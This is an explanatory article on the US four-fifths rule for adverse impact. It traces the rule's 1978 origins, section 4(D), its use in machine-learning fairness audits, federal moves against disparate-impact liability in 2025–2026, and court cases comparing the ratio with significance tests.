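# The four-fifths rule: where the 20% tolerance in fairness audits comes from and how far it can be justified

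## The calculation and the terms needed to follow it

The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb for spotting hiring practices that may disadvantage a group of applicants. Four federal agencies issued it in 1978 in their guidance on tests and other selection procedures. Under the rule, an employer's selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Researchers, software developers and auditors have since used the 80% threshold in lending, medicine and other fields.

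A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of another, called the reference group. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, a law review article by Raghavan and Kim, gives the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. With white applicants as the reference group, the impact ratio is 67/90, or 0.74, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8. If the rate for white applicants stayed at 90%, the rate for Black applicants would have to reach 72% to pass.

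Under the 1978 text (reprinted in Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022, *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*), the agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination.

"Four-fifths rule", "80% rule" and "20% relative difference" all name the same cut-off, because a rate that is less than 80% of the reference rate is more than 20% below it. In the example the shortfall is 23/90, or 26%. Papers define ε differently. In *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024), the ratio must be at least 1 − ε, with ε at 20%, while in *fairmodels* (2021), a paper on a software package for detecting bias, ε is the cut-off itself and defaults to 0.8.

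### Relative differences and percentage points

A relative difference is the gap between two rates as a share of the reference rate. An absolute difference is one rate minus the other, in percentage points. For a rate of 67% and a reference rate of 90%, the two figures are close (26% and 23 points), but only because the reference rate is close to 100%.

At other selection rates, the ratio and the percentage-point gap can rank employers differently, as two examples from Raghavan and Kim show. One employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants. Its ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, though the gap is only half a percentage point. A second employer hires 90% and 73%, so it passes with a ratio of 0.81 despite a gap of 17 points. For every thousand Black applicants, matching the white rate would mean 5 more hires at the first employer and 170 more at the second.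 Raghavan and Kim think it "not at all obvious" that the first is the more serious threat to equal opportunity.

The ratio is still the better guide to who ends up in the job. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white people apply to each employer. Black recruits then make up 43% of the first employer's intake and 45% of the second's, so the first does slightly worse on this measure. The gap in percentage points is the better guide to how many applicants lose out. Which measure matters more depends on the decision, and the 0.8 threshold doesn't help in choosing between them.

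Some analysts apply both tests. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) counts a lending model as fair on one measure if the ratio of acceptance rates is between 0.8 and 1.25, and on another if the difference is between −0.1 and 0.1, or ten percentage points either way. The first employer fails the ratio test and passes the difference test, while the second does the reverse. The two limits coincide only when the higher rate is 50%, since a fifth of 50% is ten points. The ratio test is stricter when the higher rate is below 50%, and the difference test is stricter when it is above.

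With more than two groups, an analyst has to decide which rates to compare. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, compares the highest and the lowest. Its sample data contain 18 cases in three groups, with selection rates of 75%, 50% and 50%. For these data, the library's two functions return a difference of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.67.

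Neither figure shows how high the rates are. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), an adjustment to a model of agricultural loan defaults improved the ratio between partnerships and corporations from 0.653 to 1.042, almost exact parity. It also raised the predicted default rate for every type of business from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, when the actual default rate was 5%.

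### The denominator and the two bands

In the 1978 version, the denominator is always the highest selection rate, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 and a single lower limit is enough. The Hawaii Department of Labor's *Element Eight Exhibit B* (2019) sets this out as a procedure. If 150 of 500 men and 40 of 200 women win a training place, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio is 0.67. The procedure is reversed for a negative action, where the most favoured group has the lowest rate and that rate goes in the numerator. If an employer dismissed 10% of men and 15% of women, the ratio would again be 0.67. The department warns that a result above 1 means there is an arithmetical mistake.

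Machine-learning work usually fixes the reference group in advance, whatever that group's rate is. Often this is the majority or "privileged" group. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction for course withdrawal* uses the largest group. The ratio can then exceed 1, which may mean a disadvantage for either group. A check for ratios below 0.8 would have missed the disparity in one consumer-loan model in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. The model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile as likely defaulters 2.778 times as often as those in the highest, while they actually defaulted 1.44 times as often.

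So a fixed reference group calls for an upper limit as well, and there are two candidates. Reading "20%" as plus or minus 20% gives a band of 0.8 to 1.2. The trouble is that the verdict can then change with the choice of denominator. Take selection rates of 62% and 50%:

- With the 50% group as the reference, the ratio is 62/50 = 1.24, outside the band.
- With the 62% group as the reference, the ratio is 50/62 = 0.81, inside it.

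Both lines describe the same decisions. For the test to give the same result whichever group is the denominator, the upper limit must be the reciprocal of the lower one, which is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Both 1.24 and 0.81 fall between 0.8 and 1.25, so this pair of rates passes either way. The upper limit of 1.25 allows the reference group's rate to be up to 20% below the other group's, the same shortfall that the lower limit allows in the other direction. An upper limit of 1.2 would allow the reference group a shortfall of only 16.7%.

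Papers express the reciprocal band in several ways. The *fairmodels* paper gives it as ε to 1/ε. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) takes a ratio below 4/5 to indicate bias in one direction and a ratio above 5/4 to indicate bias in the other. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) reaches the same result without an upper limit, by computing the ratio both ways round and comparing the smaller one with 80%. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* uses a band of 0.80 to 1.25 for its main test and 0.90 to 1.11 for a stricter 90% test.

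### Where the ratio belongs in a legal case

The underlying legal doctrine is disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unjustified effects on a protected group. For employment, the statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and a case under it has three steps. First, the person suing must show, usually with statistics, that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, so an employer with a ratio of 0.74 and good evidence that its test predicts job performance may have done nothing unlawful.

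Many machine-learning papers use "disparate impact" as the name of the ratio, so the same term refers to both a stage of a legal argument and a quotient. Some also present the cut-off as a legal test. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States. Raghavan and Kim reject that description because, on their reading of the case law, a plaintiff can win with a ratio above 0.8 and lose with one below it.

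The doctrine is now in dispute. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out the same three steps but argues for a narrower reading of each. Employers would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and plaintiffs would face stricter requirements for proving causation and a workable alternative. The opinion does not amend the statute or bind the courts, as the law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), and private plaintiffs can still sue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

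### The rates behind a classifier's results

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as "select" and "reject". Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on the model's decision and the case's true class. The table shows invented figures for a hiring model and 100 applicants in each of two groups, with the same selection rates as in the opening example.

| | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
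|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected (true positives) | 76 | 54 | |
| Unqualified, selected (false positives) | 14 | 13 | |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 4 | 6 | |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives) | 6 | 27 | |
| Selection rate | 90% | 67% | 0.74 |
| Base rate | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 70% | 32.5% | 0.46 |
| False negative rate | 5% | 10% | 2.00 |
| Precision | 84% | 81% | 0.95 |

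The rates differ in what they count and, just as much, in what they divide by. For group A:

- The selection rate is everyone the model selects, right or wrong, over the whole group: 90 of 100.
- The base rate is everyone who is truly qualified over the whole group: 80 of 100. It describes the applicants and would be the same under any model.
- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the model wrongly selects: 14 of 20.
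- The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it wrongly rejects: 4 of 80. Many papers report the other 76 of 80 instead, as the true positive rate.
- Precision is the share of selected applicants who are in fact qualified: 76 of 90.

An employer can calculate only the selection rate from its records of who applied and who got the job. The base rate and both error rates also depend on how rejected applicants would have performed, which the employer seldom learns. Precision depends only on the performance of the people selected, which the employer can find out.

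If this model made no mistakes, it would select the 80 qualified applicants in group A and the 60 in group B. The impact ratio would be 0.75, so the model would still fail the four-fifths rule. People have long disagreed about whether such a result shows a problem with the rule or with the world the data came from. In Fairlearn, the case for equal selection rates rests on one of two assumptions, either that the data misrepresent the groups or that they represent them correctly but the underlying difference is itself unjust. In a Title VII case, the second step would require the employer to justify the practice, but a fairness audit that stops at the ratio doesn't include that step.

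"Positive" does not always mean "favourable". In hiring, a false positive is an unsuitable applicant whom the model rates as suitable. In a model of loan default, "positive" means that the borrower is expected not to repay, so a false positive is a sound borrower who may be refused a loan. A ratio of 0.46 between two groups' false positive rates therefore favours the group with the higher rate in hiring and the group with the lower rate in lending.

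The last column of the table runs from 0.46 to 2.00 for a single set of decisions. The 1978 rule concerns only the first entry, but analysts now apply the same tolerance to the others too. In the cancer study, the clinical leaders introducing the model agreed beforehand to treat ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 as evidence of no racial bias, for true positive and false positive rates as well as for the share of patients flagged. Their agreement doesn't explain why the limit should be there. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning*, a methods paper on medical models, says that the investigator must judge what margin to use, based on what is clinically relevant. It then adopts four-fifths so that its results are comparable with other work.

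Using the same tolerance as everyone else makes results comparable, but comparability can't explain why anyone first chose 20%. The same 20% tolerance allows a gap of 18 percentage points on a 90% selection rate and one point on a 5% false negative rate. That one point may mean a few missed interviews in one decision and a few missed cancers in another. This leaves open what would make 20% the right tolerance for a given measure, group and decision.

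## The 1978 Uniform Guidelines: where the 80% figure came from and what it was for

California had a four-fifths rule before the federal government did. In the 2024 version of *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen trace the rule to employee selection guidelines that the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission published in 1972. They looked for an official written reason for the number and found none.

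Dan Biddle's 2006 handbook on employment testing includes a recollection of the drafters' meeting. By this account, the 80% rule came out of two compromises. The drafters wanted a statistical test as the first step, but they knew that the commission's consultants, who would have to enforce the guidelines, could not carry one out, so they used a simple ratio instead. Some drafters wanted to set the limit at 70% and others at 90%, and they chose 80% to "split the middle".

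The choice of threshold determined how large a gap between groups applicants could face before the rule flagged it. If the most successful group has a selection rate of 50%, a 70% rule lets another group's rate fall to 35%, an 80% rule to 40%, and a 90% rule to 45%. Selection rates of 67% and 90% have a ratio of 0.74, so they would pass a 70% rule but fail the other two.

The book was published more than thirty years after the meeting, and Watkins and Chen call the evidence anecdotal. Even if the account is true, it explains only why the number is halfway between 70 and 90, not why either camp chose its figure.

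According to the recollection, the California drafters meant the ratio to save work. If an employer passed the 80% test, there was no reason to go on to tests of statistical significance, which estimate how likely a difference at least this large would be by chance if the groups' true rates were equal.

The figure had reached the federal government by 1974, when the Office of Federal Contract Compliance, which policed discrimination by government contractors, made a ratio below four-fifths a trigger for further scrutiny in a memorandum on testing. Watkins and Chen found no earlier federal document containing the rule. It then went into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. The agencies explained the following year that they wanted to give the federal government a uniform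 position.

### Section 4(D), clause by clause

The rule is in the first sentence of section 4(D) of the Guidelines, the only sentence in that section that gives the 80% figure. The agencies say there that they will generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact and will generally not treat a higher ratio as such evidence. The sentence does not cover a ratio of exactly four-fifths.

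The reference group is the one with the highest selection rate, which need not be the majority. If Asian applicants have the highest rate, the agencies compare white applicants' rate with theirs. In this sentence the agencies were saying how they would interpret a ratio, not defining discrimination or instructing judges. "Generally" applies to both halves of the sentence, so neither a low ratio nor a high one is conclusive. Most of the paragraph containing the sentence deals with exceptions.

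**Smaller differences may still count.** One exception to the four-fifths rule covers smaller differences that are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A difference is practically significant if it is large enough to matter, whatever its statistical significance. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women take a test, and 50% of the men and 45% of the women pass. The ratio is 0.9, but 500 fewer women than men pass, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a billion times if men and women were equally likely to pass. Or suppose a background check rejects 2% of white applicants and 8% of Black applicants. The selection rates are 98% and 92%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8, yet Black applicants are four times as likely to be rejected. The agencies could pursue either employer. But Section 4(D) sets no numerical limit for either kind of significance, so an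 employer with a ratio of 0.9 could not be sure whether the agencies would find adverse impact.

The other exception is for employers who have discouraged people of a particular race, sex or ethnic group from applying. Selection rates count only people who apply, so an employer known for hostility to women might attract only a few well-qualified women, hire most of them and easily pass the four-fifths test.

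A ratio below 80% may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. For example, an employer with ten male and five female applicants might hire five of the men and one of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 20%, which gives a ratio of 0.4. If one of the men's jobs had gone to a woman, both rates would have been 40%. If the employer had chosen six of the 15 applicants at random, the women would have received one job or none about 29% of the time. In such cases the agencies may look at the employer's results over a longer period, or at what happened when other employers used the same procedure in a similar way.

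Section 4(D) also lets the agencies disregard a low ratio if a special recruitment programme has made the pool of minority or female applicants unlike the normal one. Suppose an employer usually has 100 female applicants and hires 50 of them, the same rate as for men. It then runs a campaign that attracts another 100 women, many of them with less experience, and hires 20 of those. It now hires 70 women instead of 50, but the selection rate for women has fallen from 50% to 35% and the ratio from 1 to 0.7. Without the exception, the rule would penalise the employer for recruiting more widely.

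The last sentence concerns employers who have not kept the data that the Guidelines require. If a group also makes up a smaller share of such an employer's workers in the job than of the relevant labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. Without this provision, the easiest way for an employer to pass would be to keep no records.

An investigator can apply the first sentence with a calculator, but the others require knowing how many people applied, how the employer recruited them, whether it discouraged anyone from applying, and how the selection procedure had worked in other years. These later sentences also change the California design of 1972, in which a passing ratio made further statistics unnecessary. From 1978, a large employer could pass the ratio and still have to justify a smaller difference in selection rates.

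### What a low ratio set in motion

A low ratio mattered because, under section 3(A), the agencies treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or met the terms of another section on alternatives. Validating a procedure means showing by evidence that it is related to job performance. The Guidelines do not require a validity study where there is no adverse impact, so for most employers the practical question was whether they would have to do one.

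The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. An employer can show that people who score well on the test also perform well in the job. It can show that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. Or it can show that the test measures an underlying characteristic, such as spatial reasoning, that is important for success in the job. Each kind of evidence takes time and expertise to produce. The Office of Legal Counsel, a critic of the Guidelines, counted 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a study that correlates scores with performance, 19 for a study of the test's content and 25 for a study of an underlying characteristic. The employer must also look for suitable alternatives with less adverse impact, and should prefer one if it serves the employer's purposes about equally well.

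The agencies also limited their own enforcement. Under section 4(C), on what the Guidelines call the "bottom line", they look first at the whole selection process for a job. Suppose the ratio for women is 0.6 on a written test, but the interviews favour women and the overall ratio is 0.9. The agencies would not usually expect the employer to validate the test or take action against the employer over it. There are exceptions, for example if courts have already held that a requirement, such as a minimum height, is unrelated to similar jobs.

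They had good reason to be selective, since estimates put the EEOC's caseload at up to 80,000 investigations a year. As evidence of this pressure, Watkins and Chen cite a 1978 interview in which Eleanor Holmes Norton, then chair of the EEOC, spoke of the need to prioritize cases in which the most money might be recovered for victims.

In 1979 the agencies followed the Guidelines with 90 questions and answers, and they added three more in 1980. They were meant to clarify and interpret the Guidelines "but not to modify" them, according to the introduction to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. The agencies describe the 80% figure in the answer to Question 11 as a "rule of thumb" that is "not intended as a legal definition". Its purpose was to keep their attention on serious discrepancies in hiring, promotion and other selection decisions.

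The agencies used the ratio to choose which employers to examine, and it did not decide anyone's complaint. Title VII protects individuals, so a woman rejected because of her sex has a claim even if the employer's ratio for women is 1.0.

### The case for a rough threshold, and its cost

The rule suited the task of choosing cases because it was easy to apply. The ratio takes four numbers (applicants and recruits in each of two groups), and section 4(A) required employers to keep those records anyway. Calculating it takes only division, so the Californian consultants who could not run a significance test could still use it.

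The rule was also easy to check, because an employer, an investigator and an applicant's lawyer who start from the same records will get the same ratio. By contrast, Watkins and Chen note that two commonly used alternatives, both reliable significance tests, can occasionally disagree about the same data.

The four-fifths rule was also predictable, whereas the result of a significance test depends heavily on the number of applicants. If 50% of men and 45% of women pass, the difference could easily be chance with 100 people in each group, but not with 10,000. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.9 in both cases. An employer could calculate this ratio before using a test for real, perhaps from a trial run, and have a fair idea whether the test would need a validity study.

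The number's unimpressive origin is not much of an objection to using it for screening. A screening rule has to catch large disparities, let most trivial ones go and leave staff a manageable workload. A limit of 75% or 85% would probably have worked as well, with somewhat fewer or more cases to investigate. A rough number is acceptable because someone reviews the case afterwards. An employer below 0.8 could defend its test, and the agencies could still pursue an employer above it. Without that review, 80 being halfway between 70 and 90 is a poor reason to clear or condemn a procedure.

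The cost is that a known threshold gives employers something to aim at. At 0.79 an employer faced a validity study, while at 0.81 it usually faced nothing. Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and that on the basis of a test the employer hires 100 of the men and 35 of the women. The ratio is 0.70. The employer has several ways to get above 0.8:

- It can find another test that predicts performance equally well and has a smaller gap between men and women. This is what the agencies wanted.
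- It can discourage 20 of the women who would have failed from applying. It then hires 35 women out of 80, or 44%, and the ratio rises to 0.88, although no additional woman has a job.
- It can take four of the jobs that would have gone to men and give them to women with lower scores. The rates become 39% and 48%, and the ratio 0.81. The employer has now chosen people by sex, and the four men may sue.

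Changing the pass mark can have the same effect. For example, test scores might follow a bell curve in both groups, with the women's average half a standard deviation below the men's. If half of the men pass, so do 31% of the women, and the ratio is 0.62. If the employer lowers the mark until 90% of the men pass, 78% of the women will pass too, and the ratio will rise to 0.87, even though the test and the gap in scores are the same. If the employer then hires from the top of the list, the disparity will come back at the next stage. The agencies' practice of looking at the whole process first partly guards against this.

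Watkins and Chen describe the problem as moral hazard. They consider the four-fifths rule much less demanding than the law and easier to game. They fear that firms which treat a passing ratio as proof of compliance will adjust the metric and avoid the slower, more expensive work of reducing discrimination. That is plausible, given how much a validity study involves, but they present no data on how many employers have done this.

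### Federal action in 2025 and 2026

The rule had lost some standing with federal agencies before the present administration took office. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, the successor to the office that wrote the 1974 memorandum, no longer mentioned it in the 2021 compliance manual that Watkins and Chen consulted. The changes since 2025 go much further because they target disparate impact itself.

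In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the government to reconsider investigations based on disparate-impact claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026). In February 2026 EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions, as the EEOC interpreted them, were constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel replied on 9 June that they were not.

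Its main objection is that the Guidelines allow employers to be held liable for unequal effects regardless of what they probably intended. In the Office's view, this pushes employers to hire by race to avoid being sued, and so acts as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The employer who moves four jobs from one group to another to reach 0.81 would be an example. The Office singles out two sets of rules as unlawful: the requirements for validity studies, and separate guidelines under which employers could adopt affirmative action plans.

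The Office's opinion cites sections 4(B), 4(C) and 4(E) of the Guidelines but never mentions the four-fifths rule in section 4(D). This omission weakens its argument that the Guidelines bring race into nearly every hiring decision because virtually every employment practice has "at least some adverse impact" on some protected group. Under section 4(D), a ratio above 0.8 is generally not adverse impact, and many of these differences would never lead to a validity study. The Office is more convincing when it points out that employers often cannot know whether they have a problem until they have analysed their results by group. The Guidelines list five racial and ethnic groups for employers to track, as well as the two sexes, and with so many comparisons at least one low ratio is quite likely.

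If the Office's reading prevails, section 4(D) will have little effect, whether or not anyone repeals it. The Office regards aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores as presumptively job-related, so an employer whose test produced a ratio of 0.6 would no longer have to validate it. Statistics could still be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the disparate-impact provisions in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She argues that the same legal question applies to every screening device, namely whether it measures what the job requires. She thinks AI has made this question more pressing because automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Neither she nor the Office gives the ratio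 much weight. They disagree about what an employer should have to show once a disparity is found, and presuming that the test is job-related would largely avoid her question.

The agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which took over from the Civil Service Commission, removed references to the Guidelines from its rules on federal hiring but kept the requirements that hiring procedures be job-related and professionally developed. The law firm NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, reports that the change took effect on 31 July 2026 and expects it to have little practical effect on private employers. The rule is interim, and OPM allowed 60 days for comments before deciding whether to revise, withdraw or finalise it.

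The EEOC's own rescission is further behind. The White House's public list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, includes two proposals to rescind the Guidelines, one from the EEOC and one from the Justice Department. The White House received both on 16 October 2026, and both were still pending in a version of the list whose latest entry is from 21 October. The EEOC had planned to issue its final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). No final rule appears to have followed by early December.

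Even a final rule from the EEOC would not remove every copy of the Guidelines. According to the agency's summary of its plan, other agencies could continue to interpret and apply them. eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* shows that the Labor Department's version for federal contractors was still in force in mid-June, and the October list has no proposal to withdraw it.

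A separate EEOC plan, which must still go through public comment, would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. This could affect use of the ratio more than the loss of section 4(D), because anyone can calculate the ratio without the government's approval, but only if the employer has kept the figures.

Title VII stays as it is, including the disparate-impact framework that Congress wrote into it in 1991, and state agencies and private plaintiffs can enforce it. Employers would lose what National Law Review describes as a safe harbour, an officially approved method of proving that a test is job-related. They would also lose the EEOC's written assurance that a ratio above 0.8 will generally not count against them. Judges may still rely on the Guidelines' validation standards after the rescission, since these reflect decades of research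 and Supreme Court precedent, but this is uncertain.

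## Disparate impact cases in court: the ratio against tests of chance

Congress gave the EEOC no power to make binding rules under Title VII, so courts follow its guidelines only as far as they find them persuasive. Since 1978, judges have sometimes used the four-fifths rule, but they have mostly relied on tests of statistical significance, which often give a different result.

The Supreme Court's best-known comment on the four-fifths rule is in a footnote to *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). A bank employee had challenged promotions that supervisors decided by personal judgement, and the Court held that disparate-impact claims can cover such decisions as well as written tests. Discussing what statistics a plaintiff would need, Justice O'Connor noted that critics had attacked the rule on technical grounds and that it had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts".

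Only four justices joined that part of the opinion, so the remark is not a ruling of the Court. O'Connor preferred judges to decide case by case rather than replace the rule with another number. She wrote that the Court had never suggested that any particular number of standard deviations (a common measure of how far a result departs from what chance would produce) could settle a case.

Federal appeals courts have not favored the rule either. In 1985 the Ninth Circuit noted that courts and commentators had "sharply criticized" it, and in 2010 the Third Circuit found that it had not been "particularly persuasive". Raghavan and Kim list three appeals court decisions in which a low ratio was not enough to show a disparate impact because the samples were small, and three in which a ratio above 0.8 did not automatically clear the employer. A low ratio can still help to show a disparity. In *Ricci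 v. DeStefano* (2009), a dispute over a promotion exam for firefighters, the Supreme Court cited pass rates of 64% for white candidates and 37.5% for Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. But every party in that case conceded that the exam had a disparate impact.

### Two firms with the same ratio

The main technical complaint about the ratio is that it ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with a smaller one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67 and fail the four-fifths rule. But if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 0.67 in the women's favour.

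The smaller firm could not have passed the four-fifths rule. It had five jobs to fill and equal numbers of male and female applicants, so the most even split possible was three to two, which gives a ratio of two-thirds.

A significance test does take sample size into account. It gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if men and women had equal chances. Most federal courts regard a gap as significant if the p-value is below 0.05. For the smaller firm, the standard test for comparing two proportions gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.61, which counts gaps in either direction.

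Even the larger firm's gap, with 100 applicants of each sex, is not significant. Its two-sided p-value is about 0.10 on the same test and about 0.14 on Fisher's exact test, which statisticians often prefer for small samples. If the firm had hired 45 of 150 men and 30 of 150 women, the ratio would still have been 0.67, but the p-value on the standard test would have been 0.046. Judges often express the same result in standard deviations, where 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 5%. The larger firm's gap is 1.63 standard deviations.

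This result does not show that the larger firm treats women fairly. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, warn against reading a non-significant result as evidence that the true selection rates are equal, since the sample may be too small to reveal a difference. They also warn against treating a smaller p-value as a sign of a larger gap. A p-value of 0.10 also does not mean a 10% probability that the firm treats women fairly. It is calculated on the assumption that the true rates are equal, so it can't be the probability that they are.

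### How often the rule gives a false alarm

Suppose an employer treats men and women alike, and every applicant has a 25% chance of being hired. With ten men and ten women, there is still about a 78% chance that one sex's selection rate will be less than 80% of the other's. That chance falls to about 36% with 100 of each and 0.4% with 1,000 of each. A significance test at the 5% level would give a false alarm in roughly 5% of cases or fewer at all three sizes.

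Statisticians pointed this out soon after the Guidelines appeared. Greenberg's 1979 paper, *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated how often the rule would find a disparity when the groups have equal chances, and how often it would find none when their chances differ, for a range of true pass rates. Both error rates were high in many situations. Boardman's *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, from the same year, calculated exact probabilities for an employer with a fixed number of places to fill, like the firm with five jobs.

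Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers who screen applicants with two selection procedures in sequence. They drew the majority and minority applicants from populations with identical scores, so every violation of the rule was a false alarm. The applicant pools contained 200, 400 or 2,000 people. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, and a selection rate of 10% or 30% on the predictor, the rule gave a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time.

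A single-stage lottery shows why the figure is so high. If 24 of 200 applicants (12%) are from the minority and the employer draws 20 names at random, it will pick two or three minority applicants on average. Picking two gives a ratio of 0.81, which passes, but picking one lowers the ratio to 0.39. The employer will fail the rule by chance about 27% of the time, when it draws one minority applicant or none.

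Roth and colleagues then added a significance test whenever the simulated employer failed the rule, which markedly reduced false alarms in moderately sized samples. They also describe a simpler safeguard, in which the analyst recalculates the ratio as if the employer had hired one more minority applicant and one fewer majority applicant. The lottery employer with one minority recruit would pass after this adjustment.

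The second simulation gave the groups realistic differences in average score. Employers who used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview broke the rule about 75% of the time. These violations were not false alarms in the statistical sense, because the groups really did score differently. Neither the ratio nor a significance test can establish whether the cognitive test was a fair basis for hiring.

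According to Roth and colleagues, the EEOC put the rule into the Guidelines without formally analyzing or simulating how it would behave. So nobody chose 0.8 to keep false alarms at a tolerable level, and the error rates above show that it could not have done so for employers of every size. The 5% limit on p-values is also a convention, but it has a fixed meaning, which is roughly the share of even-handed employers that the test will wrongly flag.

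The significance test, by contrast, often misses real differences when there are few applicants. If a firm's true selection rates are 30% for men and 20% for women, and 100 of each apply, the standard test will detect the difference only about 37% of the time. *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) compared several significance tests and found them all of limited value for this reason. An employer with a few dozen applicants a year can therefore treat groups quite differently for years before a test of any single year's results detects it. Pooling several years of data, as the Guidelines suggest, is a sensible remedy if the employer has kept the same procedure.

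### The Boston hair test

In small samples, employers tend to fail the four-fifths test even when they would pass a significance test. The Boston police department's drug-testing programme passed the four-fifths test but failed a significance test. From 1999 the department tested the hair of officers and cadets every year for cocaine and other drugs. Those who tested positive lost their jobs unless they accepted rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them dismissed officers, sued. They denied using cocaine and argued that the test was prone to false positives with hair types common among Black people.

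The First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) gives the results for 1999 to 2006. The rates and ratios in the table are calculated from its counts.

| | Black officers and cadets | White officers and cadets | Black ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 4,222 | 10,835 | |
| Positive for cocaine | 55 | 30 | |
| Positive rate | 1.30% | 0.28% | 4.7 |
| Pass rate | 98.70% | 99.72% | 0.99 |

The impact ratio for passing the test is 0.99, which is close to parity. Yet the difference in pass rates is 7.14 standard deviations from what equal chances of passing would produce, so chance is not a credible explanation. Black officers and cadets took 28% of the tests but had 55 of the 85 positive results. If race had made no difference, they would have had about 24.

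The department won in the district court, partly because of the four-fifths rule. The judge noted that the Black pass rate was at least 97% of the white one, and he rejected the officers' attempt to compare failure rates instead (Califano and Kappelman, 2012). The First Circuit reversed him on this point, holding that plaintiffs with competent evidence of statistical significance do not also have to show that the difference is large.

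The department also challenged the statistics. Its most serious objection was that the eight-year total counted many of the same people year after year, so the results were not independent. The figure of 7.14 depends heavily on pooling the years, because the same disparity is less likely to arise by chance in a larger sample, just as 30 tails in 40 coin tosses are much less likely than three in four. But the department supported this objection only with a vague footnote from an expert report, and the court declined to consider it further. The difference was also significant in at least three individual years (1999, 2002 and 2003).

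The judges took seriously the argument for requiring a minimum disparity. They accepted that the Guidelines treat practical significance as relevant. They also thought that a very small difference is less likely to conceal deliberate discrimination, and that an employer trying to remove such a difference cannot be confident that an alternative will do better. The text of Title VII gave little guidance, since "disparate" can mean either "markedly distinct" or just "different".

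The deciding reason was that the court knew of no generally accepted test of practical significance, that is, of how large a difference must be to matter. It feared that judges and juries would be left with a "know-it-when-you-see-it standard". It also doubted that any single measure of size could work, because the seriousness of the harm matters too. A small rise in mild side effects may be acceptable in a drug when the same rise in deaths is not. Losing a few marks on one part of a promotion exam is likewise less serious than being dismissed as a drug user.

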